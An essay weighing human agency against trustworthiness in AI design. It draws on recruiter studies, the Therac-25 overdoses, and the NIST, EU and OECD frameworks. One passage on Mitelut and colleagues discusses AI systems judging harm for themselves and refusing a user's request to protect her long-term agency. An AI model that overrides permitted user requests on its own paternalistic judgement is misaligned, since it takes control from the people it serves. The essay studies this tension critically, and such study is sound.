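# Human Agency and Trustworthy AI: Whether Keeping People in Control Matters More Than Trust

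## What human agency means in the use of computers

Human agency is a person's capacity to form an intention, act on it, and understand and shape what results. The idea has long mattered in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. People who write about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about it too. Much of their writing is about whether AI systems are trustworthy, which covers accuracy, fairness, safety, privacy and whether anyone can explain a system's output. Some HCI researchers think we should first ask whether people can still understand and direct what happens through the systems they use.

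A recruiter has two hundred applications for one job. Software reads them, discards most, ranks the rest and shows her ten names with a short summary of each. She reads the summaries and approves eight people for interview. She has made a decision, since nobody gets an interview without her approval and she could have refused all ten. But she made no decision about the hundred and ninety people she never saw, and she judged the ten on evidence the software had selected. Tony Bader, a company executive, uses nearly the same example to distinguish accountability from influence in *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece published by the World Economic Forum. The recruiter is accountable for the decision, however much of the choosing the software had already done.

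For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025 who had all used generative AI in hiring. They overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, but described software that drafted job descriptions, wrote interview questions and scoring rubrics, screened applicants and summarised interviews. One saw no need to double-check the people her tool had filtered out. Another forwarded "almost blindly" the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she saw herself as responsible and the bot as doing only what she told it to do. These are recollections from a small group (the researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn, 19 of whom took part), so they show how recruiters see their work, not whether the software changed who got hired.

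### Agency, autonomy and the sense of agency

Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own goals and values. Many writers treat it as the same thing as agency, but "agency" comes from the Latin *agere*, to set in motion or perform, and "autonomy" from the Greek for "self" and "law" (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023, *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*). Agency is mainly about who causes an outcome, while autonomy is about whose aims the outcome serves. The definition of agency at the head of this section closely follows the one in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Hattab, 2026).

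Producing a result by one's own work is different from getting a result that fits one's values, and a recruiter can have either without much of the other. Suppose she reads two hundred applications herself, but her employer has ordered her to reject anyone with a gap in employment, a rule she thinks foolish. She produces the shortlist by her own work, but it serves her employer's aims. Now suppose software picks exactly the eight people she would have picked after a week of reading, for reasons she would endorse. The shortlist fits her values, though she did little to produce it. Much of the dispute over AI and agency is about whether she has lost anything that matters in this second case.

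The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an outcome, and it can be stronger or weaker than a person's real influence. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, give the example of gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves than when someone else does, although the odds are the same. They also divide the sense of agency into an immediate feeling of "I did that", which comes without reflection, and a later judgement about who was responsible.

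Didion and colleagues ran two experiments in which people gave an instruction that a computer then carried out. In the first, participants pressed a key and the computer responded by speaking a command in a synthetic voice. The second used a game so that the outcome would matter to the players. To detect the immediate feeling of agency, the researchers used an effect called intentional binding, in which people who cause an event on purpose tend to perceive the gap between their action and the event as shorter than it was. Participants showed this effect for the computer's first response to their command but not for the final outcome. When the researchers asked them directly, however, participants judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. The result about feelings needs more caution than the one about judgements because,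 as Bennett and colleagues note, it is still unclear how intentional binding relates to what people consciously experience.

The recruiter who said the bot did only what she told it to do was making this later, reflective kind of judgement. Whether she was right depends on how much her instruction settled. "Reject anyone without a nursing licence" settles nearly everything about who goes through, while "Find me strong candidates" leaves most of that decision to the software, even though she gave the order in both cases.

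### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system despite some risk that it will fail. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system or its maker, such as reliability, safety and fairness, that would justify trust. People may trust a system that lacks these properties or distrust one that has them. The recruiter who does not check her filter trusts it. To find out whether it is trustworthy, someone would have to check, for instance, how many good applicants it drops and whether it treats men and women alike.

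Calibrated reliance means acting on a system's output when it is right and not when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. People sometimes follow advice they do not rate highly, so automation bias is not simply too much trust, although Hattab describes it that way.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 online participants acting as recruiters. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group. The fifth was unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. Without AI advice, or with even-handed advice, participants favoured White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI recommended candidates from only one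 group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the tool recommended only non-White candidates for these jobs than when they had no tool.

The researchers had deliberately matched the qualified candidates in quality, so participants lost little by following the tool's recommendation. None of the tools recommended the unqualified candidate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recommendations sway close decisions, but weaker evidence that they would lead an attentive reader to choose a clearly worse candidate. It also shows that asking people what they think of a system is a poor way to find out how much they rely on it.

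Good reliance does not guarantee agency either. If the recruiter's filter is excellent and she accepts everything it produces, her trust is deserved and her reliance is about as well calibrated as it could be. She may still not know why the filter rejected the other applicants, and she may have no way to change its criteria. A colleague who overrules the same filter out of stubbornness has more influence on the shortlist but produces a worse one.

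### How HCI researchers have used the words

Anyone who wants to protect agency has to say which of these things they mean, and HCI researchers have often not done so. Bennett and colleagues searched leading HCI journals and the field's main conference for papers with "agency" or "autonomy" in the abstract or keywords, and kept 161 papers from 1990 to 2022 that dealt with human agency or autonomy. Only 58 gave an explicit definition. In 55 the meaning was unclear or shifted within the paper, and 57 never made clear why agency or autonomy was valuable. Authors often used the two words interchangeably. Bennett and colleagues conclude that both have become vague umbrella terms for things that may or may not be related. They propose that authors say which aspect they are studying, rather than give the words up, and they identify four aspects along which the papers differ.

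One distinction is between agency as causing outcomes and agency as personal identity. Almost every paper (159) dealt with causation, whether carrying out an action or making a decision, and 54 also dealt with the user's self and values. An assistive device can increase a disabled person's causal agency by helping them get something done. But one paper warned that devices built without regard for psychological and emotional needs risk entrenching the user's dependency and loss of self.

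Papers also differ in whether they study material influence or experience. Eighty looked only at what people could actually do, 46 only at how it felt, and 33 at both. People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. In two of the studies, researchers used electrical stimulation to move participants' muscles before they could react. Participants felt more like the authors of the movement when researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, even though it still came before their own response. Bennett and colleagues see room for abuse, since an employer or a software company could offer the feeling of autonomy to hide the fact that it is taking away control. One of their examples is a company that let workers manage their own schedules, where the workers also took on more stress and unrecorded labour and skipped toilet breaks.

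Timescale matters because giving up some control now can give people more agency later. Thirteen papers studied interactions of a few seconds or less, 113 studied episodes of up to a few hours, and 77 looked at days or longer. Some people block their own access to distracting apps to reach longer-term goals. In one study, people with mild cognitive impairment accepted a veto on visits to risky websites because it let them keep using the web on their own. The recruiter might defend her filter in the same way, since handing over the first sift gives her an afternoon for interviews.

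The last aspect is independence versus interdependence. Fifty papers stressed acting without reliance on others, as in work to adapt board games so that visually impaired people could play them autonomously. Fifty-four stressed how people depend on one another, including one that held that social networks contribute to every person's autonomy. The distinction matters a great deal for AI because, if agency meant independence, any help from software would reduce it, as would any help from a colleague. On the interdependent view, the effect of help on agency depends on what sort of help it is and on whose terms it comes.

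Bennett and colleagues ran the search for their review in May 2022, before chatbots came into general use, and it would have missed papers that discussed the same problems under words such as "control". They also found no paper that measured well-being or sense of self before and after people used a system, or followed such outcomes over the long term. HCI authors who wrote that technology supports well-being by supporting autonomy were borrowing the link from other fields. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, but concede that any definition remains contentious. This is one reason critics doubt that anyone can measure agency.

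### Two ideas from the 1980s

HCI researchers were concerned about user control well before AI became a concern. In 1985 the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman published a list of rules for interface design, including "support internal locus of control". The phrase comes from psychology, where people with an internal locus of control believe that what happens to them depends mainly on what they do. An earlier wording of the rule, preserved on the website Design Principles FTW (2013), asks designers to make users "the initiators of actions rather than the responders". *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016) heads the rule "Keep users in control" and omits the sentence about initiators, but keeps the remark that experienced users want the sense of being in charge. So the older rule covered both influence and the feeling of it, while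 the newer text focuses more on what users want and what annoys them. By the older standard, the recruiter with ten names on her screen is mostly a responder, even if she started the software.

The other idea comes from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She set it out in her doctoral dissertation, which became a book in 1987. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book a landmark challenge to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the research report that preceded the book, Suchman (1985) studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans, so the system could understand users by recognising their plans. Suchman analysed the interactions between users and the machine in detail, much as a linguist analyses conversation,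 and traced the machine's basic limitation to its insensitivity to particular circumstances.

Suchman's own view was that people act in response to the situation as it unfolds, which she called situated action. She illustrated it with two navigators. The European charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars; he can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman held that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. Plans help people think about what they will do and explain afterwards what they did. In a passage from her book quoted in Svein's *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (2023), she compares a plan to a map, which nobody would say controls the traveller's movements. She added that people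 often do not know in advance what they want and recognise their goal only when they come across it.

Surati and colleagues interviewed a recruitment director who described software that looks for patterns among the people his firm has talked to, builds an ideal profile from them, and suggests a job description and an interview plan. If Suchman is right, a recruiter partly works out what she is looking for by reading applications, including the ones she turns down. Software that fixes the profile first and hides everyone who does not match it removes some of what she would have used to form her intention, so she loses some agency before she has anything to approve. Suchman was describing how people act, though, and did not claim that they choose better this way. Several of the recruiters interviewed had come to distrust polished applications and relied instead on gut feeling about who would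 fit in, which one of them admitted left a great deal of room for bias.

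## The argument that agency matters more than trust

The most direct case for putting agency ahead of trust is a short conceptual paper that Hattab, a researcher at Germany's public health institute, wrote for a workshop at a human-computer interaction conference in April 2026. He ran no experiments or user tests, so the case rests on his reasoning and on the accidents and studies he cites. The paper is about high-stakes AI in fields such as medicine, where a mistaken action can kill someone.

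Hattab starts by claiming that bad interfaces have already killed people. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after its pilots could not diagnose a stall from confusing and unreliable airspeed readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an ambiguous light led operators to believe that a critical valve had closed. In 1988, the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading its altitude and identity on their display. Hattab thinks "human error" is the wrong name for these failures. In his account, each design hid the link between what people intended and what the machine was doing, so they could not see that anything had gone wrong.

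He argues that AI makes this worse because it brings a "double uncertainty". Suppose a doctor sees on her screen that a patient has an 80% risk of sepsis. The model's prediction is uncertain, either because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little about cases like this one (epistemic uncertainty). The doctor is also uncertain about the model, since she may not know what it is doing, why it produced 80%, or what would happen if she corrected one of the readings. A good enough display could in principle show her exactly what an ordinary machine was doing, but even a perfect display of a probabilistic model could only show her a likelihood. Hattab thinks people in her position cannot act competently, because they can neither plan properly nor interpret the feedback they get.

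He concludes that writing about "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI is a dangerous distraction because it encourages people to believe in a system when they need control over it. He proposes a design that shows users causes and uncertainties and lets them intervene. He would judge it by how safely and well the person and the system perform together, which makes control valuable mainly for its results. If a system did better without its user, that evidence would count against his argument, although he also says he simply believes humans should stay in control.

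### Extension and amputation

Hattab borrows an idea from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, to explain how people lose their sense of cause and effect. In *The Gadget Lover*, a chapter of his 1964 book *Understanding Media*, McLuhan argued that every technology extends some part of the body or mind and also amputates it. The wheel, for example, extends the foot. As trade put heavier loads on people, they moved the work of the feet to the wheel, which made it far more powerful. McLuhan thought the nervous system could bear this only by going numb. He traced the name Narcissus to the Greek word for numbness, and in his reading of the myth the youth failed to recognise the reflection as his own, rather than falling in love with himself. In a passage reprinted in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*, McLuhan calls the effect a "self-protective numbing" that keeps people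 unaware of what is happening to them.

Hattab's examples are the car, which ended a culture of walking, and the telephone, which did the same for penmanship. AI extends thinking, but he argues that it also cuts off the user's direct perception of causes. People can feel what a simple tool does, but when they give a complex AI system an instruction, they cannot see how it leads to the result. The same instruction may also give a different result the next time.

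This analogy supports less than Hattab needs. McLuhan was writing about all technology, from speech to computers, so his idea gives no reason to think AI is a special threat. Hattab also cites two studies in support. One found that people tend to forget facts they expect to be able to look up online, and the other found that people did better with AI but understood their own performance less well. Neither shows that users had lost track of what caused an outcome.

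The idea of numbness is more useful. If people do not notice what a technology takes from them, their own reports of being in control are poor evidence that they are. The recruiters in Surati and colleagues' interviews, who felt fully in charge of decisions that software had partly made, are roughly what McLuhan would have expected. But his theory could fit almost anything they said. If they had complained of losing control, he could have said that they had begun to notice the loss.

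### The Therac-25 accidents

Hattab opens and closes his paper with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from the overdose or its complications. By his account, operators saw an error message they could not interpret, had grown used to minor faults, and gave lethal doses again. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in enough detail to test that account.

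The machine, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target to produce radiation that a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to guard against this, but AECL left most of the job to software on the Therac-25.

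On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return until she reached the bottom of the screen, which showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which meant a low-priority problem. The only explanation at the clinic was a sheet on the side of the machine, which listed the code as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed "P" for "proceed", her normal response to a pause.

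The patient felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, according to later simulations, instead of the prescribed 180, and died five months later.

The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software could miss a correction the operator finished within that time. One part of the program then moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam set for X-rays. The radiation was so intense that it saturated the detectors, so the display showed too small a dose.

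Much of this fits Hattab's argument. The operator formed an intention and acted on it, but had no way to perceive what her action had done. Her screen showed the electron treatment she wanted while the machine prepared to deliver something else. She testified that she had become insensitive to the messages because the machine stopped so often, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Eight months earlier, in Hamilton, Ontario, another operator had kept pressing "P" because the display showed "no dose". An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. After that accident, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make the machine stop treatment altogether when it detected such faults, but AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three.

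The next accident at Tyler fits his argument less well. Three weeks after the first, the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and ran into the room. She knew almost at once that something had gone badly wrong, which she had been unable to know in March, but the patient still died three weeks later. A clearer message or a better view of the patient might have spared the first man another dose, but it would have come too late to help the second man, because the beam did its damage in less than a second.

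Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses on his Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, and he traced the blown fuses to the same software error that had caused the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler. On the Therac-20 the error was only a nuisance, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways, but the comparison also suggests that the missing safeguards did more than the cryptic message to make the error deadly.

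These are engineering failures, and AECL's went well beyond the missing safeguards. One person had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification. Leveson and Turner conclude that the user interface, despite the attention it had attracted, was "really a side issue in the accidents".

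That is a little too dismissive, given their own evidence. The interface helps explain why operators carried on after a fault. The repairs that regulators eventually approved covered both kinds of problem. AECL had to add a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, and locks to stop the beam from firing with the turntable out of place. It also had to write readable error messages, show operators the turntable's position, and make them re-enter the whole prescription after a dose fault.

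The accidents do offer good evidence for human agency, of a kind that Hattab does not discuss. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, worked at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54. They discovered that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Other clinics had been unable to do this, partly because AECL had told them that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no other accidents. Hattab wants users to be able to steer a system while they are using it, but at Tyler it mattered more that users could investigate the machine afterwards. Leveson and Turner credit meetings of users from different clinics with much of the progress towards fixing it.

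### From trustworthy to blind trust

Even if Hattab is right about interfaces, trustworthiness could still be the right goal. He says the usual discussion treats the problem as one of believing in the system, and he contrasts agency with "blind trust". But people who call for trustworthy AI want systems that deserve trust, and they can agree with everything he says about automation bias. Hattab claims many frameworks for responsible AI prioritize cultivating trust, but he cites none.

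The people involved with the Therac-25 had plenty of trust in it. The operator in Tyler had been taught that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. After the Hamilton accident, AECL told hospitals that its changes to a switch had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. A physicist in Yakima, Washington, later wrote that because of this claim, he and his colleagues had not believed that one of their patients had received an overdose. Yet AECL admitted to the American regulator that it could not be sure what had caused the Hamilton accident. A standard of trustworthiness would have been a remedy for this blind trust, because anyone who held AECL to it would have asked for evidence and found very little.

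A better argument for Hattab's position is that systems that deserve a good deal of trust can leave people unprepared for the occasions when they fail. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Leveson (2017), looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, lists confusing reliability with safety among the mistakes that engineers still make. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, point out that users are more likely to believe an AI system if it is accurate 99% of the time. But a user can't tell from the system's overall accuracy whether a particular answer is among the 1% that are wrong. She needs a way to check the answer and a way to act on what she learns. This is a good reason to want agency as well as trustworthiness, but not to want it instead.

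Leveson also gives a reason to be careful with appeals to human control. She thinks it unrealistic to rely on operators to catch errors in time, particularly when they lack the means to do so, and she says companies then blame operators for accidents caused mainly by flawed engineering. Hattab wants people to have real control and would presumably agree. But a company could easily adopt his language while putting a person nominally in charge of a system she has no practical way to correct.

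His proposal that systems show users how uncertain they are is also limited, because a system can misjudge its own uncertainty. The Therac-25's detectors gave a clear, low reading because the true dose was beyond their range. An AI model may likewise assign high confidence to its answer on a case unlike anything in its training data, and a display that accurately reports that confidence will mislead the doctor.

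Designers also do not have to choose between agency and trust. Ben Shneiderman, who advised interface designers to keep users in control, now argues for AI systems with high levels of both automation and human control. According to Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, his aim is to produce systems that are "reliable, safe, and trustworthy". Hattab's proposals overlap with that aim, since he wants systems whose workings people can examine and would judge them partly by their safety. His disagreement with the defenders of trustworthy AI is narrower than the phrase "dangerous distraction" suggests. It concerns whether a system can be good enough, by their standards, if its user cannot direct it.

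### Other reasons for putting agency first

Developers commonly aim to make language models helpful, honest and harmless, and they check outputs for false, biased or abusive statements. Alberts and colleagues argue that an output can look innocuous by those standards and still be disrespectful in context. For example, a fitness app might congratulate someone on walking no steps that day, or an assistant might offer unneeded help or interrupt an important activity. Small slights like these can add up over a long relationship with the same system. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Alberts and colleagues propose that systems should treat people in ways that support their need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. On this view, a user can legitimately complain that an assistant is patronising even if it does everything she tells it to do, a complaint that Hattab's account would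 not support.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on how users feel. A company can make people feel autonomous while taking control away from them, as Bennett and colleagues warned. Alberts and colleagues would object to this, since they count manipulation as a harm, but a designer who only asked users how they felt might never notice it. Respect can also conflict with safety. Leveson recommends making it hard to do anything that could lead to danger. An operator who has to retype a whole prescription after every dose fault works more safely, but she may well feel that the designers think she is incompetent.

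Some philosophers are more concerned with where a person's aims come from. Carina Prunkl, who writes about AI and autonomy, distinguishes having values and decisions that are authentically one's own from having real options and being able to act on them. Hattab's interface would help with the second, but it would do little for a recruiter whose whole idea of a good candidate had come from the software's rankings over several months.

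In *Position* (2024), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Mitelut and colleagues base an argument about AI safety on this kind of influence. Safety researchers often aim for aligned systems, which do not deceive their users and act in ways people would judge consistent with their intentions and goals. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because AI can change what people intend. Suppose the recruiter asks for strong candidates every week and is always pleased with the names she gets. After a year, she asks only for the sort of person the software ranks highly. The system has never deceived her and has met her intentions every time, but she no longer thinks of some candidates she would once have looked for. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that developers may need to optimise for people's long-term agency as a separate goal, and they offer a formal definition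 of interactions that preserve it.

This is a problem for Hattab too, because his account begins with a user who forms an intention. An interface that perfectly connects her intention to its outcome protects her much less if the system helped form that intention.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. The conference paper says only that long-term agency "may be a more robust standard" than intent. A version on the forum LessWrong, *Intent aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, goes much further, predicting that developers who ignore the problem will necessarily create systems that optimise for the loss of human agency. This prediction does not follow from the fact that AI can influence intentions. Teachers, friends and books also influence intentions, often to people's benefit, and the argument needs a way to distinguish that kind of influence from the harmful kind.

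Mitelut and colleagues also doubt that having people judge whether a system is harming them would help much, since the system may have changed their judgement. They think AI systems should increasingly make these assessments themselves. Hattab wants the user to be the final causal agent, able to override whatever the system decides. If an AI system refused a user's request in order to protect her future agency, it would be doing roughly what Mitelut and colleagues recommend, but she would lose some of the control Hattab wants her to keep.

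## The case for trustworthy AI, and whether it leaves agency out

Defenders of trustworthy AI can accept most of what Hattab says about bad interfaces, but they disagree with him about who should have to make a system safe. Suppose the recruiter's filter rejects women slightly more often than equally qualified men. The recruiter is unlikely to notice, however good her interface is, because she sees ten names at a time and the pattern only shows up across thousands of applications. An auditor with the full records could find it. Giving the recruiter more control also does little for the applicants, who never use the software and have the most to lose from it.

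The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, has worked out this approach in detail. Its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. An employer that followed the framework would test the filter in conditions like those of real use, check it for bias, write down which risks it could not measure, and keep monitoring the filter during use. People who had not built the filter would help check it. Executives would take responsibility for the decision to use it, and if the risks turned out to be unacceptable, they would stop using it until the risks were under control.

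All this leaves the work to the organisations that build and use AI, which have the records and the power to change the system. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, unlike the operator at Tyler, could have fitted the safety circuit the machine lacked. Most people cannot inspect a lift cable or test a medicine. They can use lifts and medicines because checking them is someone else's job. A person who had to understand and direct everything she relied on would get very little done.

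Defenders of trustworthiness also answer Hattab's complaint about blind trust. If people rely on a system more than its performance justifies, they say, their trust is badly calibrated, and the remedy is to improve the system or tell them where it fails. NIST warns that people may assume AI works well in every setting. It wants organisations to document a system's knowledge limits so that people using its output can decide what to do with it. An expert group set up by the European Union (EU) made a similar point in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), where a draft checklist includes a question for employers about whether they have guarded against overreliance at work.

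Checking whether an AI system is trustworthy is harder than the list of characteristics suggests. NIST concedes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure trustworthiness, and that organisations can oversimplify the measures or game them. Calibration is also difficult. People in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment followed recommendations they had rated as poor, so correcting people's beliefs about a system may not correct how they use it. Evidence on everyday use raises the same doubt.

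Hattab cited no framework that puts cultivating trust first, but he could have quoted some passages that stress trust. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. In the preamble, its members call trustworthiness a key factor in the spread of AI and hope to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". NIST expects good risk management to "cultivate public trust". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, a survey of technical research, look forward to AI that people can "fully trust", though nobody should want to fully trust a system that sometimes fails. Still, all of them put the properties of the system before people's trust in it, so a company that raised confidence in its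 product without improving it would not be doing what any of them recommend.

### Trust in machines

Some philosophers object to the idea of trusting a machine. They start from Annette Baier's distinction, in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), between trusting someone and merely relying on them. For example, Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill.

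Mark Ryan applies this distinction to the EU guidelines in *In AI We Trust* (2020). On the accounts of trust he considers most plausible, we can only trust someone who has feelings or who can answer for what they do. AI systems meet neither condition, so Ryan thinks people can rely on them but not trust them. He argues that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat machines as persons and draws attention away from the people responsible. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, was harsher. In a 2019 newspaper article, published the same month as the guidelines, he called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry.

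The expert group anticipated part of this objection in its glossary, where it acknowledged that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines and explained that it also meant trust in the people and processes behind an AI system. NIST's characteristics do not depend on a machine having goodwill either. The objection is mostly to the word "trustworthy", because an employer would have nearly the same tests to run if NIST replaced it with "reliable, safe and fair" throughout its framework.

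Ryan's point about responsibility is not only about terminology. When a recruiter says she trusted the software, she is pointing to something that cannot be held responsible for a mistake, although the company that sold it and the employer that bought it both can. The frameworks guard against this by assigning duties to people, but calling a product "trustworthy" does not help.

C. Thi Nguyen offers a different reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He thinks we can trust something by relying on it without questioning its reliability, and that this kind of trust has nothing to do with goodwill. A climber trusts her rope this way, and most of us trust our calendars this way. People do this because they cannot check everything. It makes outside things part of how they act, much as their own memory is, which is why someone can feel betrayed by a phone.

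If Nguyen is right, Hattab is wrong to set trust against agency, because people extend what they can do by trusting things. A climber who kept stopping to inspect her rope would not get up the cliff. But Nguyen also warns of "agential gullibility", which is making something part of one's own agency too quickly and carelessly. The recruiter who forwarded an AI agent's choices "almost blindly" may be an example. Nguyen's account also suggests why it is hard to keep trust well calibrated. Someone who has stopped asking whether a system is reliable will have trouble noticing when it no longer is.

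### Where three frameworks mention agency

The EU guidelines explicitly include human agency, so it is wrong to say that their approach to trustworthiness leaves it out. The expert group that the European Commission set up derived seven requirements from four ethical principles, one of which was respect for human autonomy. "Human agency and oversight" is the first requirement, followed by technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission summarises the first requirement as empowering people to make informed decisions, with proper oversight as well.

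In its full text, the group went further than that summary. It wanted users to have the knowledge and tools to understand a system, interact with it and, where possible, challenge it. It also warned about systems that shape people's behaviour in ways they cannot easily detect, which is close to Mitelut and colleagues' concern about AI that changes what people intend. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide to this part of trustworthy AI, also covers the possible loss of mental abilities. It calls on AI developers to forecast such harm early and to avoid deliberately building systems that cause it. None of this was binding, though EU law has since required human oversight of some high-risk systems.

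The OECD's members gave agency a much smaller place in their five principles, which cover growth that benefits everyone, respect for human rights and democracy, transparency, safety, and accountability. The phrase "human agency and oversight" appears once, in paragraph 1.2(b), under human rights, as an example of a safeguard for those rights. It replaced the 2019 version's "human determination" in May 2024 (Giardini and Fritz, 2024, *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*). The members did not define either phrase. "Autonomy of individuals" also appears once, in paragraph 1.2(a), in a list of values that includes dignity, privacy and equality.

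Several other provisions support agency without using the word. Under transparency (1.3), those who develop and operate AI should give people information that helps them understand its output and challenge it if it harms them. Under safety (1.4), people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. Governments should also teach people the skills to use AI (2.4). So the OECD covers a good part of what agency requires, but it treats agency as a means to other things. That affects what people count. Giardini and Fritz sort 74 kinds of regulatory requirement in different countries under the five principles, so they can report that 32% of the requirements they found relate to accountability, but not how many relate to agency.

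Hattab's charge fits the NIST framework best. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI do not include agency. The word "agency" appears once in the document, in section 3.6 on privacy, where NIST mentions people's agency to consent to disclosure or to control parts of their identity such as their body, data or reputation. The same passage contains the only reference to human autonomy, since "autonomy" refers to machines everywhere else.

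NIST gives human oversight much more attention. It wants organisations to define who oversees a system (GOVERN 3.2, in its numbering), document how people will oversee its output (MAP 2.2), assess their oversight process (MAP 3.5) and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended (MANAGE 2.4). It offers less to users and the people a system affects. They should be able to report problems and appeal against outcomes (MEASURE 3.3), but NIST otherwise mostly treats them as people to consult. It describes them as part of a separate audience that informs the main one, the people who design, deploy and evaluate AI.

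A reasonable explanation for this is that NIST was writing for organisations that manage risk, and an organisation cannot easily put "the recruiter understands and directs what happens" into a test plan. But an employer could therefore work through every item in the framework without asking whether its recruiters still make the decisions attributed to them. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but these removals would not change the framework's coverage of agency.

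### Oversight is not the same as agency

The EU group and the OECD both use the phrase "human agency and oversight", as if securing one also secured the other. Oversight concerns whether someone can monitor, correct or stop a system. Agency, as used here, belongs to particular people, above all the person who uses the system and the person it judges. The EU group discussed the two under separate headings, but it also described oversight as a way to ensure that AI does not undermine human autonomy.

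An employer can have excellent oversight of a system that leaves its users and applicants with little agency. Suppose a compliance officer at the recruiter's firm reviews the filter's error rates every week, can change its criteria, and can switch it off. The recruiter still sees ten names and cannot change how the software chose them. A rejected applicant does not know what counted against him or whom to ask. Conversely, a novelist who drafts with an AI model, keeps the sentences she likes and rewrites the rest has a great deal of agency, though nobody oversees the model.

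The EU group's terms allow for this. It described three arrangements for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in use. With a human in command, someone oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decides when to use it. The human in the last two arrangements could be the compliance officer or a chief executive, and the recruiter need not be involved. Even with a human in the loop, the person who can intervene need not be the person the decision affects.

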